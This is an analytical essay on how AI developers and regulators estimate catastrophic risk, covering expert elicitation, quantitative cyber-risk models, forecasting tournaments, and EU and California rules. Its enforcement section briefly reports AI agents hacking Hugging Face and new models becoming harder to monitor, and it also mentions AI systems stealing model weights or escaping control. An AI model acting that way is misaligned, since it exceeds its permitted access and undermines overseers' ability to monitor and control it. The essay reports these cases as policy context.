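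Daniel Ellsberg challenged Savage's standards of consistency in 1961 with a thought experiment. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, which suggests they think black is less likely than red. But most would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests they think black is more likely than red. No single probability for black fits both preferences. People are choosing the bets whose odds they know, a preference economists call ambiguity aversion, and many stand by their choices after somebody explains the conflict.

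Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler showed in 1989 that such choices can follow a consistent rule. The decision-maker keeps a set of plausible probabilities, works out each option's expected result under each probability, and chooses the option whose lowest expected result is highest. Outsiders can't discover the decision-maker's single probability because there isn't one.

The rule selects the attack project for the developer's budget. Expected losses are highest when every danger is as likely as its range allows, and in that case the breach project saves $12 million, the theft project $40 million and the attack project $50 million. A milder version, α-maxmin, takes a weighted average of the worst and best expected results. Farber calls the choice of weights crucial, and here it determines which project ranks first. The breach project does if the worst result gets less than about 22% of the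 weight, the theft project does between 22% and 28%, and the attack project does above 28%. Legal Planet's *Cost Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) lists α-maxmin among the methods that agencies may want to consider, and also recommends that they explain how they chose their scenarios.

Ellsberg's reply succeeds against the general theory, but it matters less for a safety budget. None of the three projects is worth less when the dangers are more likely, so all three have the same worst case. A developer following Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule therefore spends as it would if it believed the highest probability in every range. Putting a 25% weight on the pessimistic end is equivalent to estimating the chance of an attack at about 1 in 4,000. The two theories give different results when the options have different worst cases. For example, releasing a model might help terrorists, while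 withholding it might delay a vaccine. A developer that dislikes ambiguity could then assume a high risk of terrorism when it considers release and a high risk of natural disease when it considers withholding, which no single set of probabilities would allow.

Sunstein accepts that choices imply probabilities but denies that this makes the probabilities reliable. An observer could calculate probabilities from the decisions Sunstein's two Labradors make about cars and strangers, but the dogs still face real uncertainty. Elster makes the same point about experts. A political scientist could give a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody would act on it.

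This is a good reason not to treat an implied probability as evidence about the danger, but calculating it is still a useful check on the budget. If the developer is about to fund the anti-theft project, its security staff can see that the decision makes sense only if the chance of theft is above 1.5% a year, and anyone who thinks it is nearer 0.5% can object before the company spends the money.

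## Estimating probabilities anyway, and how far to trust the results

A security officer may put the chance of theft at 0.5% a year when the budget assumes 1.5%, but if the lower figure is only a hunch, colleagues have little reason to prefer it to their own. Researchers have more careful ways of getting probabilities from experts, and since 2025 several groups have tried them on AI. A developer that relies on thresholds or scenarios instead gives up such estimates, so it should know how good they are.

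### Asking experts for a number

Structured expert elicitation is a set procedure for turning specialists' knowledge into judged probabilities. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a small pilot of one version, the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), for SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management.

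The organisers first narrow the question so that everybody should read it the same way. In the pilot, a criminal gang had already used targeted phishing emails against a large company, and the experts estimated the chance that it would then manage to build and install malware. Professional forecasters had put this at 25% without AI. The organisers showed the experts five hacking exercises and asked, for each one, what the chance would be if that exercise were the hardest the gang's AI model could solve. The fastest human team had solved the easiest of the five in 7 minutes and the hardest in five and a half hours.

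Experts first answer alone and write down their reasons. They then look at each other's answers, discuss them in a small group and answer again. The discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence, so the organisers don't press for agreement. They combine the final answers arithmetically. In fuller versions, each expert gives four numbers: a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies within that range.

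The pilot's experts thought the AI models of the time raised the gang's chance from 25% to between 30% and 35%, and that a model able to solve the hardest exercises would raise it to between 40% and 65%. But only seven people answered every question, they had 15 minutes for each exercise, and the researchers discarded the answers of two experts who had misread the question. So the pilot is better evidence about eliciting estimates than about malware. If specialists can misread a question in a supervised workshop, staff who fill in a risk register alone probably misread questions too, without anyone noticing.

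### From attackers to dollars

The chance that one step succeeds is only part of a risk. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built complete models of nine kinds of cyber attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each model multiplies four factors:

expected annual loss = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × loss per success

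As an invented example, suppose 100 gangs each make 20 attempts a year, 5% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000. The expected loss is $50 million a year. If AI raised each of these four numbers by half, the loss would be about $253 million, five times as much. An evaluator who tested only for better hacking would see only the rise in the success rate, from 5% to 7.5%.

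The chance of success is itself a product of the chances of each step in the attack. The researchers took the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hackers' tactics, and estimated the chance of each, given that the previous step had worked. They first used figures from police, government agencies and security companies to set a baseline in which attackers got no real benefit from AI. They then asked how each factor would change if attackers had unrestricted use of a model that could solve tasks of a given difficulty on one of two benchmarks. Cybench consists of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench of 40 real flaws for which companies had offered rewards.

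Monte Carlo simulation combines the experts' answers. A computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's range, multiplies the values, and repeats the process many times to produce a spread of possible losses. The spread grows quickly as factors are added. Suppose experts are 90% sure that their estimate of each of four factors is at most three times too high or too low. At the same level of confidence, the product could be up to nine times too high or too low if their errors are independent, and up to 81 times if the errors all lean the same way.

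### What the nine models found

Human experts made estimates for only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small companies. SaferAI approached 43 specialists, of whom nine agreed to take part, and each was asked for about 50 estimates. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five cybersecurity experts and asked one human specialist to look for implausible answers.

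In seven scenarios, expected losses were higher when attackers had the best AI of late 2025 than when they had none, with the largest increase in amateur phishing. Losses rose again, often by much more, when the AI could solve every task in both benchmarks. Today's models are probably closer to this second case. The main cause of the increases varied by scenario. In some, AI led to more attackers, and in others it made attacks more successful or more damaging, but the main cause was never more attempts per attacker.

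Expected losses fell in the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. Claude's reasoning was that AI tools of that time would hinder skilled attackers. But the fall is partly an artefact of Claude's ranges, which were often narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's. Cutting off a long upper tail lowers the average even if attackers do just as well.

Nine humans also estimated the ransomware scenario, which gives some idea of how far to trust the simulated experts. Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but its figures for quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The humans expected a much larger rise in total losses, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. Either the estimates for the other eight scenarios are too optimistic or the humans were too pessimistic, and it isn't yet clear which. The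 humans also made odd mistakes. One gave a figure for AI-assisted attackers that was a third of the baseline without AI, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

The human estimates were also so skewed that the average loss was higher than three-quarters of the simulated losses. Budgets are normally based on the average, which here depends on the extreme cases that experts know least about.

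Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, but think the models can help people set priorities. That seems fair within a single scenario. SaferAI's *Quantitative AI risk assessment* reports that in the ransomware case, attackers without AI find it harder to gain higher privileges on a machine than to move between machines, while the reverse is true for attackers with AI. A defender can use that finding without believing the dollar figures. Comparing scenarios is riskier when humans estimated one and Claude estimated the rest.

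The models have a more basic problem with unprecedented attacks, because they scale up a baseline. If nobody has ever tried an attack, the baseline number of attackers is zero, and multiplying it still gives zero. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that such attacks need a different approach. Scaling is also unreliable when an attack would be far larger than any before it. One report listed in GovAI's *Threat Modeling* concerns a catastrophic cyber attack on the US power grid, which would have to black out about 100 million people for a week. That is some 10,000 times more disruptive than any cyber attack on a grid so far, so records of past attacks are weak evidence about it.

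### The parts or the total

A commenter on SaferAI's post argued that the researchers should simply describe an AI model to cybersecurity experts and ask what annual damage they expect. The experts could then account for effects that the nine risk models leave out, such as profitable attacks attracting more attackers and companies improving their defences after heavy losses.

SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and cited studies from the 1980s and 1990s in which breaking a question down gave better estimates. People asked for an overall estimate may also be imagining quite different attacks, and defenders can't tell from an overall estimate which step to block.

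The commenter's best point was that if experts agree on every part but disagree about the total, they must disagree with how the researchers combined the parts, and consensus on the parts hides this. One remedy is to ask the same people to estimate both the parts and the total, then check whether the product of the parts is close to the total. SaferAI would like to do this but has not had the time or money. A single scenario costs $10,000 and takes eight weeks.

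### Twenty-four risks in one band

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent survey, questioned 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. It was a Delphi study, so participants saw each other's anonymous answers between rounds and could revise their own. For each kind of risk, experts spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how much harm they expected overall in the next five years. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy.

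The experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe if organisations and governments carried on as they were. If they took "pragmatic and cost-effective" precautions, five risks stayed above 10% and none fell below 5%. The table shows the five risks with the highest expected severity.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, no new precautions | 95% interval | With precautions |
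|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% | 5% to 10% |

These figures are too close together to rank the risks. Their intervals overlap heavily and cover only the uncertainty in the panel's average, not the chance that the whole panel is wrong. All 24 risks would fall in the same band on the UK register's scale, 5% to 25%, because the published reductions imply that none started much above 22%.

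The questionnaire may have caused some of the bunching. An expert who had no idea what to expect and gave each level the same number of points would put 20% on catastrophe, close to the highest averages in the survey. A few alarmed people can also raise an average sharply. If nine experts say 1% and one says 91%, the average is 10%. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of people judging each risk ranged from 34 to 163. A risk could rank higher just because the people who specialise in it are more worried.

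The word "catastrophe" also covers losses of very different sizes. At $15 million a life, the value the Cato Institute used, a million deaths equal a loss of $15 trillion, or 150 times the financial threshold. Two risks that each have a 12% chance of catastrophe could therefore differ a hundredfold in expected loss. Readers also can't combine the 18 figures into one overall probability. If the risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%, but Saeri and colleagues warn against this reading because the catastrophes are probably correlated.

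So the survey is a reason to take AI risk seriously as a whole, but it is little help in dividing a budget. The last column is the most useful for that purpose, because it shows that experts expect precautions to cut the chance of catastrophe from competition by nearly 60% and from dangerous capabilities by about 45%. But the survey didn't specify the precautions or ask what they would cost, so different experts may have had different measures in mind.

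Rankings also depend on the question asked. Overreliance on AI ranked twentieth by severity but eighth when every expert picked three top concerns from the full list. A survey designed for budgeting could give the same panel two precisely defined events and ask how many times as likely one is as the other.

### Experts against superforecasters

Saeri and colleagues accept that people who answer surveys on AI risk may be more worried than their peers, and that superforecasters usually give extreme outcomes much lower probabilities than specialists do. The Forecasting Research Institute had measured the gap between superforecasters and specialists in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. According to Williams, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts took part. They worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and could earn money for accuracy and for persuading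 others.

In the tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity (about 800 million people) within five years, a far stricter test than in the 2026 survey. Extinction meant fewer than 5,000 survivors. Hadshar reports the median forecasts for AI.

| Outcome caused by AI | AI experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.35% | 0.01% | 35 |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 5% | 0.73% | 7 |
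| Catastrophe by 2100 | 12% | 2.13% | 6 |
| Extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.38% | 8 |

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that after months of argument neither side had materially moved the other. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when embarrassing feedback is a long way off. *Why They Disagree* (2025) reports that opposing experts in a separate project also converged very little after months of structured discussion of AI risk. It attributes their dispute mainly to different views of cause and effect, and only slightly to different values.

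The experts were also more likely than the superforecasters to have attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had done so, according to a passage that a reader quotes beneath the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

Although the two groups' estimates of the danger from AI differed sixfold, both gave AI the largest share when asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 for reducing existential risks. The superforecasters did so even though they thought a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 was nearly twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, at 4% against 2.13%. When they divided $50 billion in an imaginary world with no existing spending, they put nuclear risk first. Hadshar's explanation is that they saw AI as underfunded at the time.

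### The first scores

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, none of them about catastrophes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups underestimated AI progress. On four measures of it, experts had given an average probability of 24.6% to what happened, and superforecasters 9.7%. One measure was whether AI would reach gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which experts had put at 8.6% and superforecasters at 2.3%. Both groups were too optimistic about green hydrogen and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air.

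Across the participants, accuracy on the short-run questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-run risk. The scores therefore don't support the conclusion that the AI experts are right about the danger because they were less wrong about the progress.

Assuming faster AI progress does not settle the disagreement either. After the tournament, participants estimated the chance of extinction by 2100 on the assumption that, by 2070, AI would be able to replace human labour cheaply or transform the economy as profoundly. Under that assumption, the estimate rose from 0.225% to 1% among the superforecasters who answered, and from 2% to 6% among the experts. Even if both groups agreed that such AI was coming, their estimates would still differ sixfold because they disagree about what it would do.

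The typical participant did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend, but the group's median forecast was much more accurate than most individuals' forecasts. This supports combining forecasts from many people, at least for the ordinary kinds of questions that could be scored.

### Why nobody knows who is calibrated

Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they call 10% likely happen about 10% of the time. This is easy to check for rain but much harder for catastrophes. Suppose one forecaster gives each of many unrelated disasters a 1% chance and another gives each 0.1%. Each disaster that doesn't happen shifts the odds towards the second forecaster by a factor of only 0.999 ÷ 0.99, or about 1.009. Moving from even odds to 20 to 1 that the second forecaster is right would take about 330 such questions, all without a disaster. Distinguishing 0.1% from 0.01% in the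 same way would take more than 3,000.

Because the long-run questions can't be scored for decades, the tournament used reciprocal scoring, which rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say. The rationale is that someone who understands the arguments should be able to predict what other careful people will conclude. Those who scored best gave lower estimates of risk. But the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, many of whom had discussed forecasts together at length, so it may reflect familiarity with each other more than insight.

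Research on human judgement gives more reasons for caution. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* (2022) summarises literature which finds that people tend to overestimate the probability of rare events and mostly give ranges that are too narrow. *The limits of forecasting methods in anticipating rare events* finds fundamental weaknesses in expert judgement, statistical forecasting, Delphi studies and prediction markets. It also considers scenario planning problematic, so switching to scenarios would not avoid the difficulty.

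The wording of a question can affect estimates more than the forecaster's knowledge does. In a public survey held alongside the tournament, people gave far lower estimates of the probability of extinction when they answered in odds, such as 1 in 10,000, than when they answered in percentages. A reader of the institute's announcement put the difference at a millionfold. A member of the institute's staff, speaking personally, was surprised by the size of the effect, expected it to be smaller among the tournament's participants, and said that there was very little research on forecasting low probabilities. Even an effect a thousand times smaller would be a thousandfold difference, much larger than the gap between the experts and the superforecasters.

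Jeffrey Friedman, a political scientist quoted by the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, found that forecasters gained most from precise numbers when the probabilities were very small. But his example is the difference between 5% and 2%, and somebody who can tell those apart may not be able to tell whether another event has a 1 in 10,000 or a 1 in 1,000,000 chance.

### One number, a range or a blank

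A wide range can be more useful than a single best guess. The imaginary developer put the annual chance of a biological attack between 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 1,000. Suppose it is 90% sure that the true chance lies in that range, and its uncertainty follows a bell curve on a scale where each step is tenfold. The middle of the curve is about 1 in 32,000, while the average is about 1 in 3,500. The $10 million project against an attack breaks even at an annual chance of 1 in 5,000, so the developer would reject the project if its register recorded the middle value and approve it if the register recorded the average.

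About two-thirds of that average comes from the 5% chance that the true figure is above 1 in 1,000. The range shows the staff that they should be arguing about the top end, which they couldn't tell from either number alone or from a blank cell.

Ranges can be misused too. Nobody could show that a range from almost zero to 50% was wrong, so a range is only informative if its author says how confident they are in it and why. A range is also easily lost when someone copies only its middle value into a slide, just as climate researchers reused RCP8.5 without its developers' description of it as a high scenario. Rounding helps a little, because "roughly 10% to 30%" suggests less false precision than "21.5%".

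A developer that wants to release an AI model would prefer a low risk estimate, and multiplying many factors together makes one easy to produce. Lowering each of four factors by 30% cuts the total by 76%, and none of the changes need look dishonest. People whose careers depend on a danger being serious may feel pressure to raise the estimate. It helps if outsiders choose the experts, and if the organisers publish every answer and ask the same questions about each new AI model, so that convenient changes are easier to notice.

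Stating thresholds in words instead of numbers doesn't remove the pressure to change them. SaferAI points out that companies can easily revise such thresholds when they become inconvenient, and critics could cite Anthropic's dropped automated-research threshold as an example.

The usual defence of rough estimates is that people can challenge an explicit guess but not a hidden one. Murray and colleagues make this argument for their cyber models, saying that experts can use published numbers to find exactly where they disagree, which they can't do with Anthropic's "low" or "very low". This has partly held up in practice. Because forecasters had written down figures for AI progress, it was clear within three years that they had underestimated its speed. The 2025 forecasts of biological risk could be corrected for the same reason. But the tournament's participants challenged each other's explicit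 guesses about extinction for four months, and almost none of them changed their estimates.

Explicit numbers seem to help people agree only where evidence can arrive in time to correct the numbers. Such evidence is available for many parts of an estimate, such as how often novices succeed in a laboratory or how many ransomware gangs are active, but much less so for the overall chance of catastrophe. A developer can reasonably give fairly narrow figures for those parts and revise them as results come in, while reporting the chance of catastrophe as a range that covers several powers of ten.

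## What AI regulators accept

The European Union's rules require developers to estimate risk, but the estimate can be rough. For an AI-assisted biological attack, a developer can satisfy the rules by giving a probability range that covers several powers of ten or by just calling the attack "unlikely". Testing models against capability thresholds without giving an estimate is not enough. California requires large developers to describe their thresholds but not to give a probability.

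### The EU procedure

The EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, the same two quantities that a risk register lists as likelihood and impact. Article 55 requires companies to assess and reduce the "systemic risk" from their general-purpose models, which is roughly the risk of serious harm across the EU from the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

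The Act does not specify a method. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, July 2025) supplies one, a procedure that a company has to complete before it puts a model on the market.

The company first lists the systemic risks, which must include four: loss of control over a model, cyber attacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. It then writes scenarios for each risk (Measure 2.2). Under the Code, the number and level of detail of these scenarios need only be appropriate. A company could use the UK's reasonable worst case, but the measure doesn't require it to choose a severe scenario over a mild one.

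Next the company analyses each risk. It tests the model, collects outside evidence such as incident records, forecasts and expert opinion, and builds a risk model from the scenarios (Measure 3.3), much as Righetti traced the steps from a capable novice to an epidemic. It must then estimate the probability and severity of the harm (Measure 3.4). The estimate may be a word such as "moderate", a cell in a matrix such as "unlikely" with "high" severity, or a range of percentages paired with a range of losses in euros. None of these formats requires a count of past cases, so a probability based on judgement is enough.

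The company uses capability thresholds, which the Code calls systemic risk tiers, to decide whether the risk is acceptable (Measure 4.1). It must define the tiers by what a model can do, but may add other measures, including risk estimates. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. For risks outside the compulsory four, the company may use another test if tiers are unsuitable.

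| Method | Status in the Code | What the company still chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | Required for every risk it identifies | How many, how severe and how detailed |
| Risk modelling based on the scenarios | Required | The technique, if it is state of the art |
| Estimate of probability and severity | Required | Words, a matrix or numbers |
| Capability tiers | Required for the four compulsory risks, and the default for others | Where each tier starts and how large the safety margin is |

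The EU accepts capability thresholds as a way of making decisions and requires them for the risks it considers most serious, but a company can't substitute them for an estimate. The company must consider the results of its analysis when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. It must also justify how its tiers keep the risk acceptable, which for a biological tier requires some judgment about how many people will attempt an attack.

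Capability tiers are even less help with another requirement, that the *overall* systemic risk be acceptable as well as each separate risk. Ability in biology and ability in hacking have no common unit, so a company can't add them up. It could combine probabilities. If four independent risks each had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in some period, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 3.9%. A company that had only rated each risk "unlikely" couldn't calculate the total this way.

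### Forecasts, margins and expiry conditions

The Code also requires a company to estimate, for each risk with tiers, when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The company may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it has to state its assumptions. This is close to estimating *q*, the probability that a condition comes true, which conditional analysis can leave out. So a company that follows the Code estimates both how likely a capability is to arrive by a given date and how much harm would follow.

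The safety margin has to allow for improvements after testing, tests that failed to draw out a model's full ability, and safeguards that people get around. The company must also consider how accurate similar assessments have been in the past, which could widen the margin a good deal. A company whose own forecasts had missed by as much as the 2025 biology survey did on virology would struggle to defend a thin margin.

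Before release, the company sends the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, a report explaining why it considers the risk acceptable. The report must include the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. For a biological threshold, one might be evidence of many more attempted attacks than the company had assumed. This is a good rule for unprecedented risks because it makes the company state in advance what would change its assessment.

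If the risk isn't acceptable, or soon won't be, the company has to add safeguards and assess the risk again before it proceeds. Where necessary, it must also restrict the model, withdraw it or keep it off the market. On paper, this requirement is firmer than the promise Anthropic dropped in February 2026, because the Code has no exception for a company whose competitors are less careful. However, the company itself decides what counts as acceptable.

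### Are words good enough?

A company can comply with Measure 3.4 of the Code by rating a risk's probability as "unlikely", without giving a number. There is a reasonable case for allowing this. Forecasters' estimates of the probability of AI catastrophes differ by factors of six to 35, and a rule that demanded percentages would probably produce many precise figures with little evidence behind them. The Code also recognises the precautionary principle, under which a lack of good data does not justify ignoring a danger. If rough ratings are allowed, a company at least can't omit a danger on the grounds that it can't be measured.

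The drawback, as with Anthropic's verbal ratings, is that the AI Office can't easily tell whether two companies use a word to mean the same thing. The office could attach percentages to the words, as the UK does, without asking for more precision than anyone has.

Companies may also become less free to express risk estimates in words. The Code lists one-word scores among its examples, so a company could fairly rely on them today. But companies have to use "at least state-of-the-art" methods of risk estimation, and SaferAI's published cyber risk models show that numerical estimates are possible for some harms. If numerical methods became standard practice, the AI Office would have a good argument that a one-word score such as "moderate" was no longer state of the art.

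GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* (October 2026) finds that existing requirements give companies considerable discretion over how they evaluate, document and communicate biological risks. Companies use different methods, baselines and report formats, so their results are hard to compare. GovAI recommends that companies report uplift in a standard format and link each capability threshold to a named response. Both changes would help the AI Office more than requiring an exact probability of attack, because researchers can measure uplift and inspectors can check whether a company has carried out its response.

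Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* that companies decide what "safe" means, which evaluation counts as conclusive and when to stop testing, and that nobody requires them to disclose that these are decisions. Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them. This would help outsiders compare companies, but it wouldn't settle how much risk the public should bear. Koessler and colleagues thought regulators had the most legitimate claim to decide that, but the Code lets the companies decide.

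### Whom the Code binds

Signing the Code is optional. The European Commission says companies that sign will have less paperwork and more legal certainty than those that prove compliance in other ways. It formally confirmed on 1 August 2025 that the Code meets the requirements of the Act's relevant articles, according to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*. But the Code states that following it isn't conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

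By February 2026 the Code had 29 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026). Its safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. The chapter's chairs assumed that about five to 15 companies had such models, according to a statement reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. If they were right, at least 14 of the 29 signatories had no such models and did not have to follow the chapter.

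A company that doesn't sign the Code can show compliance by another appropriate method, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It would still have trouble avoiding an estimate of probability, because the Act applies to it anyway and includes probability in its definition of risk. According to GovAI, the Code also informs the Commission's view of the alternatives that non-signatories propose.

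The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them for the first year. Models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply (Hill, 2025, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*).

### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can also fine a company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The higher limit applies, which is the percentage for any company with a turnover above €500 million.

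The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that companies with systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that the Commission had asked how companies stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. The Commission didn't send these questions to every company, because it had already been in close contact with some.

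All four subjects concern safeguards and oversight. Virkkunen didn't mention probability estimates or where to place tiers, although the written questions may have covered them. Starting with safeguards makes sense because an inspector can check within weeks whether a company protects its model weights, while nobody can verify its estimate of the probability of a biological catastrophe.

The requests followed several security incidents, including one in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considers it new for the Commission to publicly raise the possibility of a recall in connection with specific incidents.

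By November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

Answering the first of these questions requires a frequency. Catastrophic loss of control has never happened, but smaller failures now have, and a regulator can count them. The count won't give the probability of a catastrophe, because most small failures may have little in common with a large one, but a regulator can use it to check a company's risk ratings. If a company rated loss of control "very unlikely" in spring, had several incidents over the summer and kept the same rating in autumn, the AI Office could ask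 what evidence would change the rating. The Code supports asking this, because it treats serious incidents and near misses as possible grounds for reassessing a company's whole framework.

Three civil society groups argue in an open letter, also covered in Uuk's summary, that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results, and to use its full range of powers, up to fines and removal from the market.

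Some of that capacity is on its way. SecureBio (2026) announced in February that the AI Office had chosen it to develop biological threat evaluations, in a consortium with SaferAI, GovAI and others. If the AI Office ran the same test on every company's model, it could see whether one company's tier was much looser than another's. It would still have to decide which results were too dangerous.

Official guidance has so far been clearer about who should manage risk than about how to estimate it. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets Commitment 8, which divides responsibility into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. It doesn't cover how to set a tier or choose a probability, but a company could still apply the division to its estimates by having different staff produce and check them. The AI Office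 has also discussed with signatories how information on real-world use could improve risk assessments, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*.

### California: thresholds without a number

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, is mainly a disclosure law. It requires large frontier developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to comply with it. The framework must describe how the developer defines and assesses thresholds for identifying capabilities that "could pose a catastrophic risk", and how it applies safeguards based on the results. The law does not require developers to estimate a probability for these thresholds (State of California, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

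Likelihood is part of the definition of catastrophic risk. The definition covers a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyber attack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control.

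"Foreseeable" and "material" both call for a judgement. Lawyers could argue over whether a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of a million deaths is material, and the law gives no figure to settle it. But a developer can comply without stating a figure of its own, whereas the EU Code requires it to either give one or describe the risk in words.

The limit of 50 people is far below the million deaths Saeri and colleagues gave as an example of catastrophe. A developer that set its thresholds only for pandemics could miss an attack that met California's definition, such as the poisoning of people in one building.

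The law also excludes information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source, such as a textbook or website, that isn't a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data). This gives developers a stable baseline, because they can't claim the exclusion by showing that a rival's chatbot already gives the same advice. The EU Code is more lenient on one point, since it exempts companies from its security requirements for a model that is less capable than one anybody can already download.

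A more serious limitation is that SB 53 covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 apparently took fewer. If Anthropic counts training calculations as the law does, its framework duties under SB 53 don't extend to those models, however they score on a biology test. The EU's threshold is ten times lower. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year afterwards, whether to update the law's definition of covered models. The exclusion of models that might score highly on such tests looks like a strong reason to update it.

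The law doesn't require developers to get the state's approval before releasing a model, and it sets no maximum level of risk. It relies on publicity and on penalties for breaking its rules. A developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. When it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessment and of how much outsiders were involved. It must also send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. These rules wouldn't have stopped Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause, but they would require a public explanation for such a change.

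California's ban on misleading statements may matter most for risk ratings. A developer must not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, unless it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances. The ban therefore covers a public rating of "very low", even though the law doesn't require developers to give one.

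### New York, Washington and London

New York came closer to regulating the risk itself. The RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Applying that test would have required considering likelihood. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. The amended law drops the ban and largely follows California in requiring developers to publish frameworks and report incidents. Developers can therefore comply in both states without estimating a numerical probability.

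The US federal government's criteria are harder to assess, because it hasn't published which test results would lead it to object to a model. It does commission tests. Before its EU contract, SecureBio won an award for biological threat evaluations from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates AI models. But a developer that knows the subject of a test still doesn't know the pass mark, or whether officials weigh the score against the chance that anyone will attempt an attack, so it can't write a threshold that it knows will satisfy them.

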